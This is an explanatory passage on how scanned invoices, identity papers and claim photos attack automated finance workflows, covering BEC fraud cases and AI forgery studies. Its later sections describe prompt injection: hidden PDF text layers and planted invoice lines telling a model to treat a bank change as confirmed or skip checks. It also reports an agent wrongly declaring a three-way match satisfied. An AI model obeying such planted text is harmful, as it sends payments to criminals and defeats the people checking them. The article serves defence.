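# Scanned invoices and documents as an attack surface for automated financial workflows

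## How a scanned document becomes a payment, an account or a settled claim

Document automation software in finance reads a business document, then acts on its contents or prepares the action for a person. Companies use it in accounts payable (AP), the function that receives, checks and pays suppliers' invoices. Banks use it for "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the identity checks that a financial firm must make before and during a customer relationship. Insurers use it to process the papers and photographs that come with a claim. In each case the document comes from an outsider who usually wants money or an account, and who decides what the document contains. This makes document intake an attack surface, a place where someone outside a system can put something into it.

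Payment offices treated invoices as claims to be checked long before they had software to read them. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide from the US Congress's audit agency, gives the traditional order of events. An official authorizes a purchase, an employee receives and checks the goods, the invoice arrives, officials approve and authorize the payment, and the money goes out. When the invoice arrives, the buyer can therefore check it against two records of its own, the purchase authorization and the record of the goods received.

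Suppose a food company orders 40,000 printed cartons at $1.205 each from a packaging supplier it has used for years. The warehouse receives the cartons, and an invoice for $48,200 arrives by email. The letterhead, order number and amount are all correct, but the bank account is new. The company can't tell from the invoice alone whether the supplier changed banks or a criminal got into the supplier's mailbox and edited a genuine invoice, a fraud known as business email compromise (BEC).

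Invoices, identity papers and claims all pass through roughly the same six stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | An email attachment, upload, paper scan or phone photograph | Stored pages and a tracking record | The sender controls the content, the receiving firm the channel |
| Conversion | The stored pages | Characters, an image prepared for a model, or both | The firm's software, working on a file the sender made |
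| Extraction | Those characters or images, and a list of fields to fill | A record of names, dates, amounts and account numbers | The firm picks the fields; the sender supplied the values |
| Checks | The record, and whatever the firm knows from elsewhere | Agreements and exceptions | The firm, as far as its other records are really its own |
| Decision | The record and its exceptions | Approve, hold or refuse | An employee, a fixed rule or a model |
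| Action | The approved record | A payment, an open account or a settled claim | Whoever has access to the payment or account system |

### Intake

*Operationalizing Document AI* (Fehlis, Bengfort and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that processes thousands of multipage documents an hour. Its front end accepts a document, stores each page as an image, opens a tracking record and puts the document's number in a queue. A classifier then sorts the pages by type. A small local model compares each page with stored examples, and when its confidence is too low, which happens on about 4% of pages, a larger model classifies the page. Together, the two models sort 96% of pages correctly at about a tenth of the cost of using the larger model alone.

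The classifier determines the page type from the page's appearance, and the type determines which fields the software looks for later. The sender therefore already has some influence over how the system treats the document. This is also where the system first relies on what the carton invoice shows about its origin. It files the invoice under the packaging supplier because the letterhead and email address give that name. A criminal can copy the letterhead, and one who controls the supplier's mailbox can also send from the real address.

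A bank opening an account online may know even less about the sender. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, describe a "remote unattended" identity check as fully automated, with the applicant sending documents from a place and a device that the checking firm does not control. An insurer's claim file combines several kinds of document. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists medical records, adjusters' notes, call transcripts, claimants' statements and settlement papers. The insurer's staff wrote some of these and the claimant wrote others, and a model that reads the whole file receives them together.

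### Three ways to read a page

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns an image of text into characters. *Invoice Information Extraction* (Yashwant, Paikray and colleagues, 2025) describes templates as the oldest way of using OCR on invoices. For each supplier's layout, somebody marks the rectangles that hold the total and the invoice number, or writes search patterns for dates and amounts. This works on known layouts but breaks when a supplier redesigns its invoice.

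A newer arrangement keeps the OCR and passes its text to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to its input. In Fehlis and colleagues' system, the OCR engine outputs every word with its position on the page and a confidence score. The software then joins the pages and sends the text to an LLM, along with instructions for that kind of form and a list of fields to fill. Nobody has to draw rectangles for each supplier. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the business-software company SAP, reports that the vast majority of mature industry systems still run OCR first and then a separate extraction model.

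A vision-language model (VLM) can process a scanned document without OCR. It takes images and text together as input and outputs text or tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to do something, such as post an invoice or send an email.

Whether models read images more accurately than OCR text depends a lot on the OCR software. Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, gave eight models the same documents as images and as text from Docling, an open-source converter. On scanned invoices, the best model got 92.7% of fields right from the image, and no model got more than 64.0% from the converted text. On scanned receipts, the best results were 87.5% from images and 47.0% from text. Shen and colleagues used SAP's own OCR engine on supply-chain and finance documents and found almost no gap. Their best average scores were 76.8 from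 images alone and 74.1 from OCR text, on a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed and wrong fields. The converter therefore probably caused much of the difference that Berghaus and colleagues measured. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones should do better. Fehlis and colleagues keep OCR mainly because it costs less and records where each word stood, which an auditor can check.

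On clean, computer-generated invoices, the best model in the Berghaus results read 96.5% of fields correctly, but the models did far worse on the IBAN, the international bank account number, than on any other field. They confused zero with the letters "O" and "U". These errors matter more for fraud than the averages do because the IBAN determines where the money goes. A clerk who sees garbled account numbers every week can also easily dismiss one that really is different as another misreading.

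A PDF can have a text layer, which consists of characters stored inside the file that need not match what the page shows. Some software reads only those characters, some reads only the page image, and some reads both. Anthropic's service for its Claude models uses both, converting each page into an image and supplying the extracted text with it, according to the company's developer documentation, *PDF support*. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) used only the text and lists this as a limitation, since the conversion discards visual and structural information. The model then receives no indication of whether a line was in large print or invisible.

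### What the checks compare

Extraction turns the carton invoice into a short record of the supplier, order number, quantity (40,000 units), amount ($48,200) and account number. The account number looks as reliable as the other fields. If the software does not also note that the number came from the page, later stages can easily mistake it for the company's own data, making this a second point where the document is trusted without a check.

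The main check in accounts payable is the three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021) calls it standard best practice and specifies that quantities and price should be compared. The carton invoice passes because the company ordered 40,000 cartons, received 40,000 and was billed for 40,000 at the agreed price. The match correctly establishes that the company owes $48,200, but it does not check bank details.

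Bank details belong in the supplier master file, the company's own record of approved suppliers and their accounts. If the payment software always takes the account from the master file, a new number on an invoice has no effect except perhaps to raise an exception. The payment can still go to a criminal if someone clears the exception by copying the new number into the file. The same office's *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters* (2023) describes how these thefts begin with a simple request to change a supplier's details, and puts the losses that governments had reported to the office since 2021 at $6.8 million, some of it later recovered. It advises phoning the supplier on a number already on file and barring the clerks who process invoices from editing supplier records. A clerk who calls the number printed on the invoice may well reach the criminal instead of the supplier.

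Models can get the three-way match wrong even when the invoice is genuine. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent (a model that works through a task by making tool calls) handles a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The purchase-order record shows the order as approved but the procurement department's approval as pending, and the supplier's record is flagged for procurement review. The agent sees that the amounts agree and the order is marked "approved", and declares the match satisfied. Its reasoning at that step doesn't mention a record of receipt. Its written procedure was also out of date, because current policy required procurement review above $25,000. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests general-purpose agents on a similar task. The agent must match six invoices line by line and post only those that agree fully. In one variant, a goods receipt changes during the task because the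 warehouse rejected some units.

NIST divides identity checks into resolution, which establishes whether the claimed identity picks out one real person; validation, which checks whether the paper is genuine and its details are accurate; and verification, which checks whether the applicant is the person it belongs to. Validation includes comparing the details with authoritative or credible outside sources, which serve as the master file does in other checks. A bank has some choice in how far it goes beyond the paper, because the customer-identification rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lets it verify customers through documents, other methods, or both.

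Claims are harder to check because there is often no purchase order to compare them with. Lieberthal and colleagues built a prototype for actuaries that extracts facts from each document and combines them into one summary of the claim. The model must cite evidence and give a confidence score for each value, and the software checks that the cost figures agree with one another. These safeguards mostly test whether the file is consistent with itself, and the team acknowledges that they cannot fully prevent "coherent-but-incorrect" readings. They were describing accidental misreadings, and their tests used synthetic claims, but a well-made false medical report would pass the same checks. Their full list of 36 variables also includes fraud risk, which the model would rate partly from documents the claimant supplied.

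### Decision and action, with or without a person

Older practice splits the decision to pay into two parts, which GAO distinguishes as administrative approval and payment authorization. For administrative approval, someone in the unit that ordered the goods confirms that they arrived and met the specification. Payment is authorized by a designated officer, who can be personally liable for a wrong payment. The Washington State Auditor's Office adds a dollar limit for each approver and advises against circulating the list of limits, since a forger could use it.

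At the food company, an approver now opens the carton invoice. The screen quite possibly shows the extracted fields and a green mark for the match. Unless it also shows the supplier's old account number beside the new one, the approver has nothing to object to, and the signature adds the approver's name but no information beyond what is already in the document.

Some firms use straight-through processing, in which no person handles the invoice between arrival and payment. Paying invoices without checking each one first is older than this software. According to GAO, US agencies began in the 1960s to examine a random sample of small invoices instead of every one, and in the 1980s they expanded "fast pay", which authorizes payment first and confirms later that the goods arrived. In 2000 the invoice limits were $2,500 for sampling and $25,000 for fast pay. GAO accepted that sampling would let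 more overpayments go undetected, as long as the savings outweighed the expected losses. Fast pay was open only to suppliers with a good continuing relationship, and a fake invoice in an established supplier's name exploits that kind of reputation.

Full automation still seems to be rare. The magazine International Finance reported on a survey of 225 finance leaders at midsize companies in September 2025, in which 4% had automated everything from invoice to payment with no manual step. The survey came from Ottimate, which sells accounts payable automation. In *The State of Accounts Payable Market Report 2026*, from the trade network SSON, most organizations reported automation levels below 20%. Yashwant and colleagues recommend that firms track the straight-through rate together with the false auto-approval rate, which covers approvals the software should not have given. The false auto-approval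 rate is the greater concern, and a firm that measures it only on ordinary invoices will learn little about how its software handles hostile ones.

Systems differ widely in what they allow a model to do at this point. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a warranty complaint and suggests a repair, and a human adjuster decides. A finance agent is a model that reads documents and can make tool calls in financial systems, and some can prepare or post transactions. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), also from SAP, argue in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* that company agents need permission boundaries and fixed validation rules, because capability alone does not make them safe to leave running. In the carton case, the last point of trust is the payment instruction. If the agent fills in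 the account from the invoice record, the master file gives no protection.

### Why a model can mistake data for orders

A template reader copies whatever appears in its assigned area of the page. It can copy a wrong number, but it can't follow instructions written in the document. Language models can, because of how they receive their input.

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Mo and colleagues give the standard formula, which for a fixed model reads:

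P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Here x is the entire input as one sequence of tokens, and y is the answer. Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the input and everything the model has written so far. In the warranty system, x includes the customer's complaint. The formula has no separate variables for the firm's instructions and text from strangers.

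Yashwant and colleagues describe a typical prompt for reading an invoice. It contains a role for the model, the task instructions, the output format, perhaps some examples, and then the OCR text of the invoice. Anthropic's sample code likewise puts the PDF and the user's question in the same message. The model therefore receives a sentence written by the company's programmer and one printed by the supplier at the foot of the page as tokens in the same input x, and either can change the probabilities of the model's output.

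Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model processes so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because the model receives its instructions and the document through the same input. Developers put markers around the document and train models to give outside text less authority. These measures make the model less likely to obey planted text, but they do not create a separate input for instructions. A clerk who reads "no approval needed" on an invoice knows that suppliers do not set company policy. A model will usually disregard the phrase too, but that is a weak basis for a payment control. The planted text can also come from outside the invoice. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a test in which an agent auditing supplier invoices encounters an instruction in the output of one of its own tools.

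### Three kinds of attack

A false document gives every reader the same false information. Examples include the carton invoice with a criminal's account number, a forged passport and a generated photograph of a dented car. Reading such documents more accurately does not help, because even a perfect reading of the invoice produces the criminal's account number. The firm has to check the information against another source, such as the master file, a phone call or the authority that issued the passport.

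Other documents show one thing to people and another to software. The carton invoice could display the supplier's old, correct account number on the page while its text layer contains a different one. Someone could also alter the image so slightly that a person sees the same digits but a model reads new ones. Human review is the usual check on automated reading, but it can fail completely here because the approver who opens the file sees the correct account number. To catch the switch, the approver has to compare the page with what the software extracted from it.

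A document can also contain instructions to the model. The carton invoice might include a line, visible or hidden, instructing the model to treat the change of bank as already confirmed. The harm depends on what the model can do. A model that only fills in fields can return a wrong value, which a later check may catch. A finance agent with write access to the master file could change the account there, and every later comparison with that file would then show no mismatch. An attacker can also combine methods by putting a false account number in a PDF layer that no person sees and adding an instruction to skip the check that would have caught it.

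## Invoice fraud against people and rule-based software

Criminals used false invoices and emails to redirect payments long before language models could process them. In 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on nine public companies that had lost about $100 million to business email compromise, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq quotes the SEC's finding that the schemes "were not sophisticated in design or the use of technology."

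### Fake executives, real mailboxes and new bank accounts

In the simplest version, the criminal needs no invoice and just emails someone in the finance department under the chief executive's name, telling them to send money. In the SEC's cases, the emails came from forged addresses and went to mid-level finance staff. The National Law Review lists their common features: poor grammar, secrecy, urgency, a hint of government oversight and some business in a foreign country. This fraud defeats the approval step, where a clerk checks that someone with enough authority wants the payment made, because few employees will overrule the chief executive. The demand for secrecy also keeps the clerk from asking a colleague.

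A criminal who takes over a supplier's mailbox can base a payment request on a real transaction, because the mailbox holds the supplier's correspondence with its customers. The criminal can also ask the customers for any missing details. In the SEC's cases, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, scammers wrote to the employees who bought goods and got them to reveal details of actual purchase orders and invoices. The criminal then requests payment to a new account. The three-way match and a check of the sender's address both pass, as they would for the carton invoice, and the customer pays. Several of the companies in the SEC's cases discovered the fraud only when their suppliers asked why they hadn't been paid.

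If the customer takes bank details only from its supplier master file, the criminal has to get that file changed. One email can be enough. Surfside Beach, a small town in South Carolina, lost $545,000 after receiving an email from a look-alike domain with instructions to pay a contractor by ACH instead of by paper check, according to Kroll's *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026). ACH is the US network for transfers between bank accounts. A town that has always mailed checks to a contractor may have no account number on file to compare with the new one.

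CBS News reports that a receiving bank had already flagged one of Baltimore's payments to a hijacked supplier account as fraudulent and returned the money. On January 5, 2021, the criminal asked the city to switch to yet another bank and sent a letter and a voided check in the supplier's name. Someone claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer also phoned the finance department about the change. Two days later the city paid $376,213, of which the bank later froze $38,730. The call may have reassured the staff, but it didn't verify the request because the criminal's side placed it.

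In a later case, someone posing as a regular public works contractor changed the contractor's bank details with the same city. The receiving bank noticed that the account holder's name did not match the company's. According to the Baltimore Banner, an official said the employees had broken no policy, since the person had submitted all the documents required to change the account. This is arguably worse than a clerk's carelessness, because the procedure itself accepted documents as proof even though anyone can make them.

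### A forged conversation, an invoice and a tax form

A newer pattern combines the fake executive with the fake supplier. Kyle Eaton of Sublime Security, an email-security company, analyzed an email in which a criminal had made up a four-message conversation between the target company and ServiceNow, a large business-software firm. In the oldest message, a ServiceNow executive announces that an invoice is on its way. An employee of the target company confirms this and says whom to send it to. ServiceNow then complains of late payment, and the employee approves the invoice. The employee's name was real, but the email came from an unrelated Japanese address, and any reply would have gone to a third domain.

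Microsoft (2026) almost certainly describes the same campaign, since the look-alike ServiceNow domain and the reply domain both match. The criminals registered both domains on July 31, 2026, and between August 3 and 5 they sent more than a million emails, 88% of them to people in the United States. Each email carried a chief executive's approval and an invoice for just under $50,000, made out to the recipient's own company. The bank accounts varied by target.

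The forged conversation answers the questions a clerk would otherwise ask, which IRONSCALES, another email-security company, puts as "is this ours, and who authorized it?" In a similar case it examined, an invoice for the chief executive's coaching went to a named controller instead of the shared accounts payable address. That should have looked odd, but the forged reply explained it. The choice of purchase probably helps too, because a clerk wouldn't expect a delivery record for a software subscription or coaching. The invoice will probably still lack a matching purchase order, but a clerk who has just read the chief executive's forged approval has a reason to clear that exception.

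Eaton's example also came with a W-9, the US tax form that gives a customer the supplier's name and taxpayer number. Companies normally ask for one when they add a supplier, so sending it in advance removes another reason to contact the real firm. Everything on this form was public information. Sublime Security describes another campaign in which the W-9 had a fake Social Security number and a nonexistent person's signature.

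PDF files can retain earlier versions of their contents, and Eaton recovered the earlier versions of the W-9. It began as a blank scan, then became a form for a company called Scaled Solutions USA, LLC, and finally one for ServiceNow. Other attacks impersonated different suppliers with forms whose earlier versions contained the same blank scan and Scaled Solutions details, but a clerk who opened any of them would have seen only an ordinary tax form.

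From June 2024 to December 2025, analysts at the security company Fortra tracked an invoice fraud group they call Scripted Sparrow. They estimate that it sends 10,000 to 50,000 emails a day, and they counted 249 bank accounts linked to it at 42 institutions (Help Net Security, *Clipping Scripted Sparrow's wings*, 2025). Its emails carry a forged approval and a PDF of either an invoice or a W-9. Many security filters find little to flag because the emails contain no malicious software or links to fake login pages.

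### What the losses add up to

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts the complaints that victims file with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Each mean in the last column is the report's loss figure divided by its complaint count.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2,946,830,270 | about $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2,770,151,146 | about $129,000 |
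| 2025 | 24,768 | $3,046,598,558 | about $123,000 |

From 2024 to 2025, losses rose by 10% and complaints by 16%, so the mean loss per complaint fell. A few very large cases raise the mean, so the typical loss is probably well below it. One city government office in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million in April 2025, about 49 times the mean.

That case also shows the value of information from outside the document. A month earlier, a Missouri home buyer had received an email, supposedly from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million for a property. The FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze the receiving account. When Oregon's report came in, the team searched its records and found that the city's money had gone to the same account, a link the city could not have found from its own payment instructions. The receiving bank alerted the sending bank, which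 was able to issue a recall.

Only 135 of the 2025 BEC complaints, about half a percent, mentioned artificial intelligence. They accounted for $30.3 million, or about 1% of BEC losses. The real share is probably a good deal higher, because the FBI bases the AI label on the information reported, and victims often can't tell whether AI was used. The FBI makes a similar point about investment scams, where many victims do not realize that AI may have played a part. In the ServiceNow campaign, the evidence of AI use was in comments in the email's code, which mail programs do not display. (Criminals can also put instructions for a model there, which is a separate attack.) Eaton thought the comments were remnants of a prompt and was fairly certain that AI had written the thread. Microsoft was more cautious and said that such signs do not establish how much of the content AI produced.

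The $3.05 billion in reported BEC losses shows that the problem is large and isn't shrinking, but it is neither a total for BEC nor a measure of invoice fraud. The FBI can count only what victims report, and an unknown number never do, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. Some victims file twice, although the FBI tries to remove the duplicate losses, and amounts can change as investigations proceed. The BEC category also includes home buyers like the one in Missouri, who have no accounts payable department.

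### The second Quanta

The best-documented case involves Google and Facebook, which had far more money to spend on controls than a small town. It is often described as a fake-invoice fraud. CyberScoop, for example, reported that Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, sent the companies fraudulent invoices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* describes a different role for the invoices.

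Both companies regularly bought hardware from Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese manufacturer, in transactions worth millions of dollars. Rimasauskas registered a company with the same name in Latvia and opened accounts for it at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. LSM, Latvia's public broadcaster, found it listed as Quanta Computer Inc. SIA, at an apartment building in the city of Daugavpils. Employees and agents of the two American companies then received emails from accounts made to look like those of Quanta's staff. The emails contained instructions to send money the companies owed for real goods to the Latvian company's accounts, and the companies did so repeatedly from 2013 to 2015.

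After the emails got the companies to send the money, forged documents helped it through the banks, which would want to know why an unknown firm was suddenly moving tens of millions of dollars. Rimasauskas arranged for the banks to receive invoices, contracts and letters that appeared to carry the signatures of the American companies' executives, along with fake corporate stamps. Meanwhile, he had the money wired on quickly to accounts in Latvia, Cyprus, Slovakia, Lithuania, Hungary and Hong Kong.

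The three-way match could not have helped here either. A bank caught the later Baltimore fraud by comparing the payee's name with the account holder's, but that check might well have failed here because the account did belong to a company called Quanta Computer. Someone would have had to notice that the supplier's bank and country had changed, and then check the change with the manufacturer in Taiwan.

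US prosecutors did not name the victims, but a Lithuanian court document identified them as Google, which paid over $23 million, and Facebook, which paid nearly $100 million, according to *Lithuanian man brought to US to face $100 million fraud case* (2017). Lithuanian police arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017, and Lithuania extradited him that August. He first pleaded not guilty, then pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud in March 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Pleads Guilty To Wire Fraud*. In December 2019, a judge in New York sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. The companies said they had recovered most of the money, according to Computing's *US court jails scammer who fleeced Facebook and Google out of $120m*.

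### What fixed rules compare, and what they miss

Invoking the chief executive's authority does not work on rule-based software, which reads a page with OCR, compares a few fields and stops the payment if a comparison fails. To get a false claim past it, a person has to know or guess which fields it compares.

A basic rule against duplicate invoices blocks an invoice if its supplier, number and amount all match those of a paid one. If the food company has paid its packaging supplier's invoice 10482 for $48,200, a second copy numbered 10482-A counts as a new invoice, and so does one with the letter "O" in place of the zero. OCR can cause the same failure without fraud, by misreading a digit when someone scans an honest invoice twice. The company could flag every invoice that repeats a supplier and an amount within a month, but it would also stop invoices for regular orders of the same quantity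 of cartons.

The purchase order is a better defense here. If the software subtracts each billed quantity from the quantity received, the first invoice uses up all 40,000 cartons and the copy has nothing left to match. This doesn't work for subscriptions, consulting and other bills that have no delivery record.

Approval thresholds have a similar weakness because the rule is applied to one amount at a time. Petrone, a Yale medical school employee, could approve purchases below $10,000 on her own. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, from at least 2013 she ordered millions of dollars' worth of electronics with the school's money, split the purchases into orders below the limit and had the goods shipped to an out-of-state business that resold them. The IRS's *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics* puts the total at $40 million. If every order was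 below $10,000, she needed more than 4,000 of them. The suppliers and hardware were real, and the false statements were on Yale's internal forms, where she described the purchases as equipment for particular medical studies. A running total for each employee or supplier would have shown the pattern.

Outsiders use thresholds too, but they have to guess the amounts. Scripted Sparrow keeps its invoices just under $50,000, which Fortra's analysts describe as a standard limit for manual approval. The ServiceNow invoices and the carton invoice were for almost the same amount. A company that sets its limit at $50,000 because other companies do makes it easy for outsiders to guess.

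Look-alike supplier names exploit the allowance firms make for OCR errors. Because the software misreads letters, requiring an exact match with the supplier master file would reject many honest invoices, so firms often accept a near match. An invoice from "Northfeild Packaging" can then pass as one from Northfield Packaging. This does little harm if the payment still goes to the account in the master file. The harm is much greater if a clerk adds the misspelled company as a new supplier, because the rule does not check how a name got into the file and every later invoice from that company will match its own record exactly.

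The last example is mobile check deposit. Many banks let customers deposit a paper check by photographing it with a phone. Software reads the amount and the printed numbers that identify the bank, the account and the check. The customer keeps the paper check and can photograph it again for a second bank or cash it at a counter. Each bank can compare a new deposit with its own earlier ones but may not know what the other has accepted. The bank that has to pay the check can spot the repeated check number when the second payment request arrives, but the customer may have withdrawn the money by then.

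Both photographs show a genuine check, and the OCR may have read every digit correctly. The only false part is the implication that nobody has deposited the check before, and the picture doesn't show whether anyone has. The companies targeted in the ServiceNow campaign were in much the same position as the second bank. Microsoft found that the invoice numbers stayed largely the same across targets, which anyone with several of the emails could notice, but a company that had received only one had nothing to compare it with.

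### What carries over to language models

Most of these criminals needed only a believable document or email and a process that would accept it. Some broke into a supplier's mailbox, but none had to break into the system that made the payment. A company that replaces the clerk or the OCR rules with a language model keeps the same process unless it also changes what counts as proof. Baltimore's requirements for a new bank account would have been just as easy to meet if a model had checked the papers.

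A model could do some parts of the job better. Given the company's past invoices, it could probably recognize 10482-A as a copy of 10482, or link purchases that someone had split. It could also detect, as Microsoft's analysts did, that the forwarded messages lacked the date lines that real ones have.

But a model also reads the part of the email that fixed rules ignore. Ordinary software with a $50,000 limit stops a $60,000 invoice for review even if the email includes a forged approval from the chief executive. If a model decides whether the invoice needs review, that approval, written to be convincing, becomes part of its evidence. A story that persuades one clerk may fail with the next, but many companies may run the same model, so an email that gets past it at one company has a good chance of working at the others.

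## Forged and AI-generated invoices, identity papers and claim photographs

OCR software copies the text on a page even when the page is an obvious fake. In *Image Generation and Learning Strategy for Deep Document Forgery Detection* (2023), researchers blanked out some words in document images and added others, leaving mismatched fonts and background colors. The OCR software still reproduced the edited text. The paper concludes that the software had worked correctly and that catching forgeries requires a separate detection function.

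### Identity papers that opened real accounts

The best official evidence concerns identity papers. In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau to which banks report suspicious activity, issued an alert about deepfakes, realistic but false media made with AI (FinCEN, 2024). Financial firms had reported more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated images of driver's licenses and passports, and some had combined them with stolen or invented personal details. They opened accounts with some of these identities and used them to receive and launder money from check fraud, loan fraud and other schemes. Because the firms only suspected that AI had produced the documents, the alert is better evidence that criminals open accounts with forged papers than that they use AI to make them.

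Criminals can also buy forgeries. In *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced that Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian who helped run the OnlyFake website, had pleaded guilty, and that the site had sold more than 10,000 fake identity documents. According to the security company Bitdefender, the site operated from 2021 to 2024 and offered licenses from all 50 US states and passports from about 56 other countries. Customers could choose a flat scan or a realistic photograph. Prosecutors said buyers mainly used the documents to get past KYC checks at financial institutions and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to SC Media's *Man pleads guilty to operating AI fake ID website OnlyFake*.

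OnlyFake advertised its use of "neural networks", but Vinogradov (2026) suspects in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that it mostly filled in ready-made templates, perhaps using AI for portraits and signatures. Samples from VerifTools, a similar service, contained traces of ordinary image-editing software. Some of what banks report as AI forgery may therefore be the work of older methods such as templates and manual image editing.

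*AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry statistic that digital document forgeries rose 244% in 2024 and overtook physical counterfeits. Such statistics are weak evidence of how much forgery has grown, because companies that sell detection can count only the forgeries they catch, and their totals also rise when they gain customers or improve their software.

### What a false identity must get past

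An online KYC check typically asks for a photograph of an identity card and a selfie, and sometimes for live video. The card has to match the issuing country's design, and its portrait has to match the selfie. The applicant supplies both pictures, which weakens the face match. A criminal can put a generated face on the card and submit another picture of the same face as the selfie, or put their own face on a card with a victim's details.

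Live video is harder to fake, but FinCEN describes webcam plugins that feed previously generated video into the check as if it came from the camera. Other applicants claim repeated technical glitches or ask to switch to another means of communication. FinCEN still recommends live checks, because a criminal with tools that generate answers may still give inconsistent ones. Scam AI, a company that builds fraud detectors, reports that detection scores are more than 30 points lower (out of 100) on its 847 face-swap videos and images from real tools than on academic tests. The figure comes from a vendor's own test set, but criminals do use the commercial tools that academic tests often leave out.

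Vinogradov thinks people may overestimate the danger from generated identity cards. He prompted several public image models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana, and examined the results as a document expert would. The models copied the general look of a card but not the textures that different printing methods leave, or the granular glitter of iridescent ink. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, a summary of the study, also reports unstable typography and oversmoothed surfaces. The study was a qualitative test of simple prompts, and newer models may do better. The larger problem is that a bank's software checks a phone photograph instead of the card itself. The photograph may not preserve fine print textures, and one still picture can't show how a hologram changes as the card tilts. A remote check could therefore accept some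 of Vinogradov's samples even if an expert would reject them all.

Researchers also have trouble testing the software on real cards. Few images are public because of privacy law, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document attacks, so many teams train and test on synthetic ones. For *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) designed imaginary identity cards with real people's faces and altered them with generative tools. Leading forgery detectors struggled with the altered cards. A bank can't assume that a detector's score on imaginary cards will hold for its own applicants' cards.

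### Invoices, receipts and bank statements

A forger with a genuine document needs to change very little of it. An image model can replace a small area with pixels that match the surrounding font and paper, a technique called inpainting. Wu and colleagues used it to change one number in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. Each edit cost about a cent and took less than a second, and the typical edit covered 0.9% of the picture. For comparison, *Find it again* (2023), an earlier collection of 988 scanned receipts, contains 163 forgeries.

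Forging a PDF doesn't require an image model. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, started with 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar documents. They had AI coding agents replace the owner's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants. The fonts, layout, amounts and dates didn't change, so every sum was still right. The sums on the carton invoice would also still be right if the criminal changed only its account number.

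The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* shows bank transfers, flight cancellations and medical prescriptions that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated from scratch in seconds. They look convincing, but an image model draws numbers without calculating them. For *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) generated 935 receipts by having a language model write the text with correct sums and an image model turn it into a photograph of a receipt. The best detector in their test reported that the items did not add up to the subtotal in 97.2% of the pictures.

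The checks a forgery must pass depend on the firm's other records. An invoice from an invented supplier should fail because it has no matching purchase order. But an employee's lunch receipt has no purchase order even when it is real, and a lender often reviews an applicant's bank statement before any bank has confirmed it. In those cases, the document's appearance carries too much weight.

Ren and colleagues tested that kind of review. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing each received one applicant's package, without a warning that anyone had altered it. They returned 132 judgements and marked 115 files as clear. Only 14 judgements (10.6%) raised a concern that came from the forgery. All 14 involved inconsistent numbers, such as an account number that changed between two parts of the same statement. Reviewers also complained about cropped-looking transactions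 and uneven backgrounds, but the genuine statements had those too.

The study had only three reviewers, each paid $25 or $30 for a task of up to three hours, so its results are weak evidence about lenders in general. The packages contained no genuine files, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. Ren works for Scam AI and is also an author of *AIForge-Doc* and *GPT4o-Receipt*, so a company that sells detectors was involved in all three papers.

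### Damage photographs and medical bills

Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, warn that fabricated documents and synthetic images make new kinds of insurance fraud possible. A claimant could add a crack to a photograph of an undamaged television, make a small dent larger, or raise the amount on a genuine clinic bill. The photograph has to fit the policy and the story of the accident, and convince an adjuster or a model. The insurer often has no earlier picture of the television to compare it with. A medical bill is easier to check because the insurer can ask the clinic.

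The closest experimental evidence comes from *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence. Participants missed 43.1% of the synthetic pictures of damaged electronics and appliances, and they called 51.3% of the real receipts and lists synthetic. Their reasons for doubting the real documents included creases, blurred parts and warped edges, all of which are normal on thermal paper. An insurer that only told its staff to be more suspicious would therefore probably reject more honest claimants, and it might still accept synthetic photographs of damaged goods.

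### How software looks for a forgery

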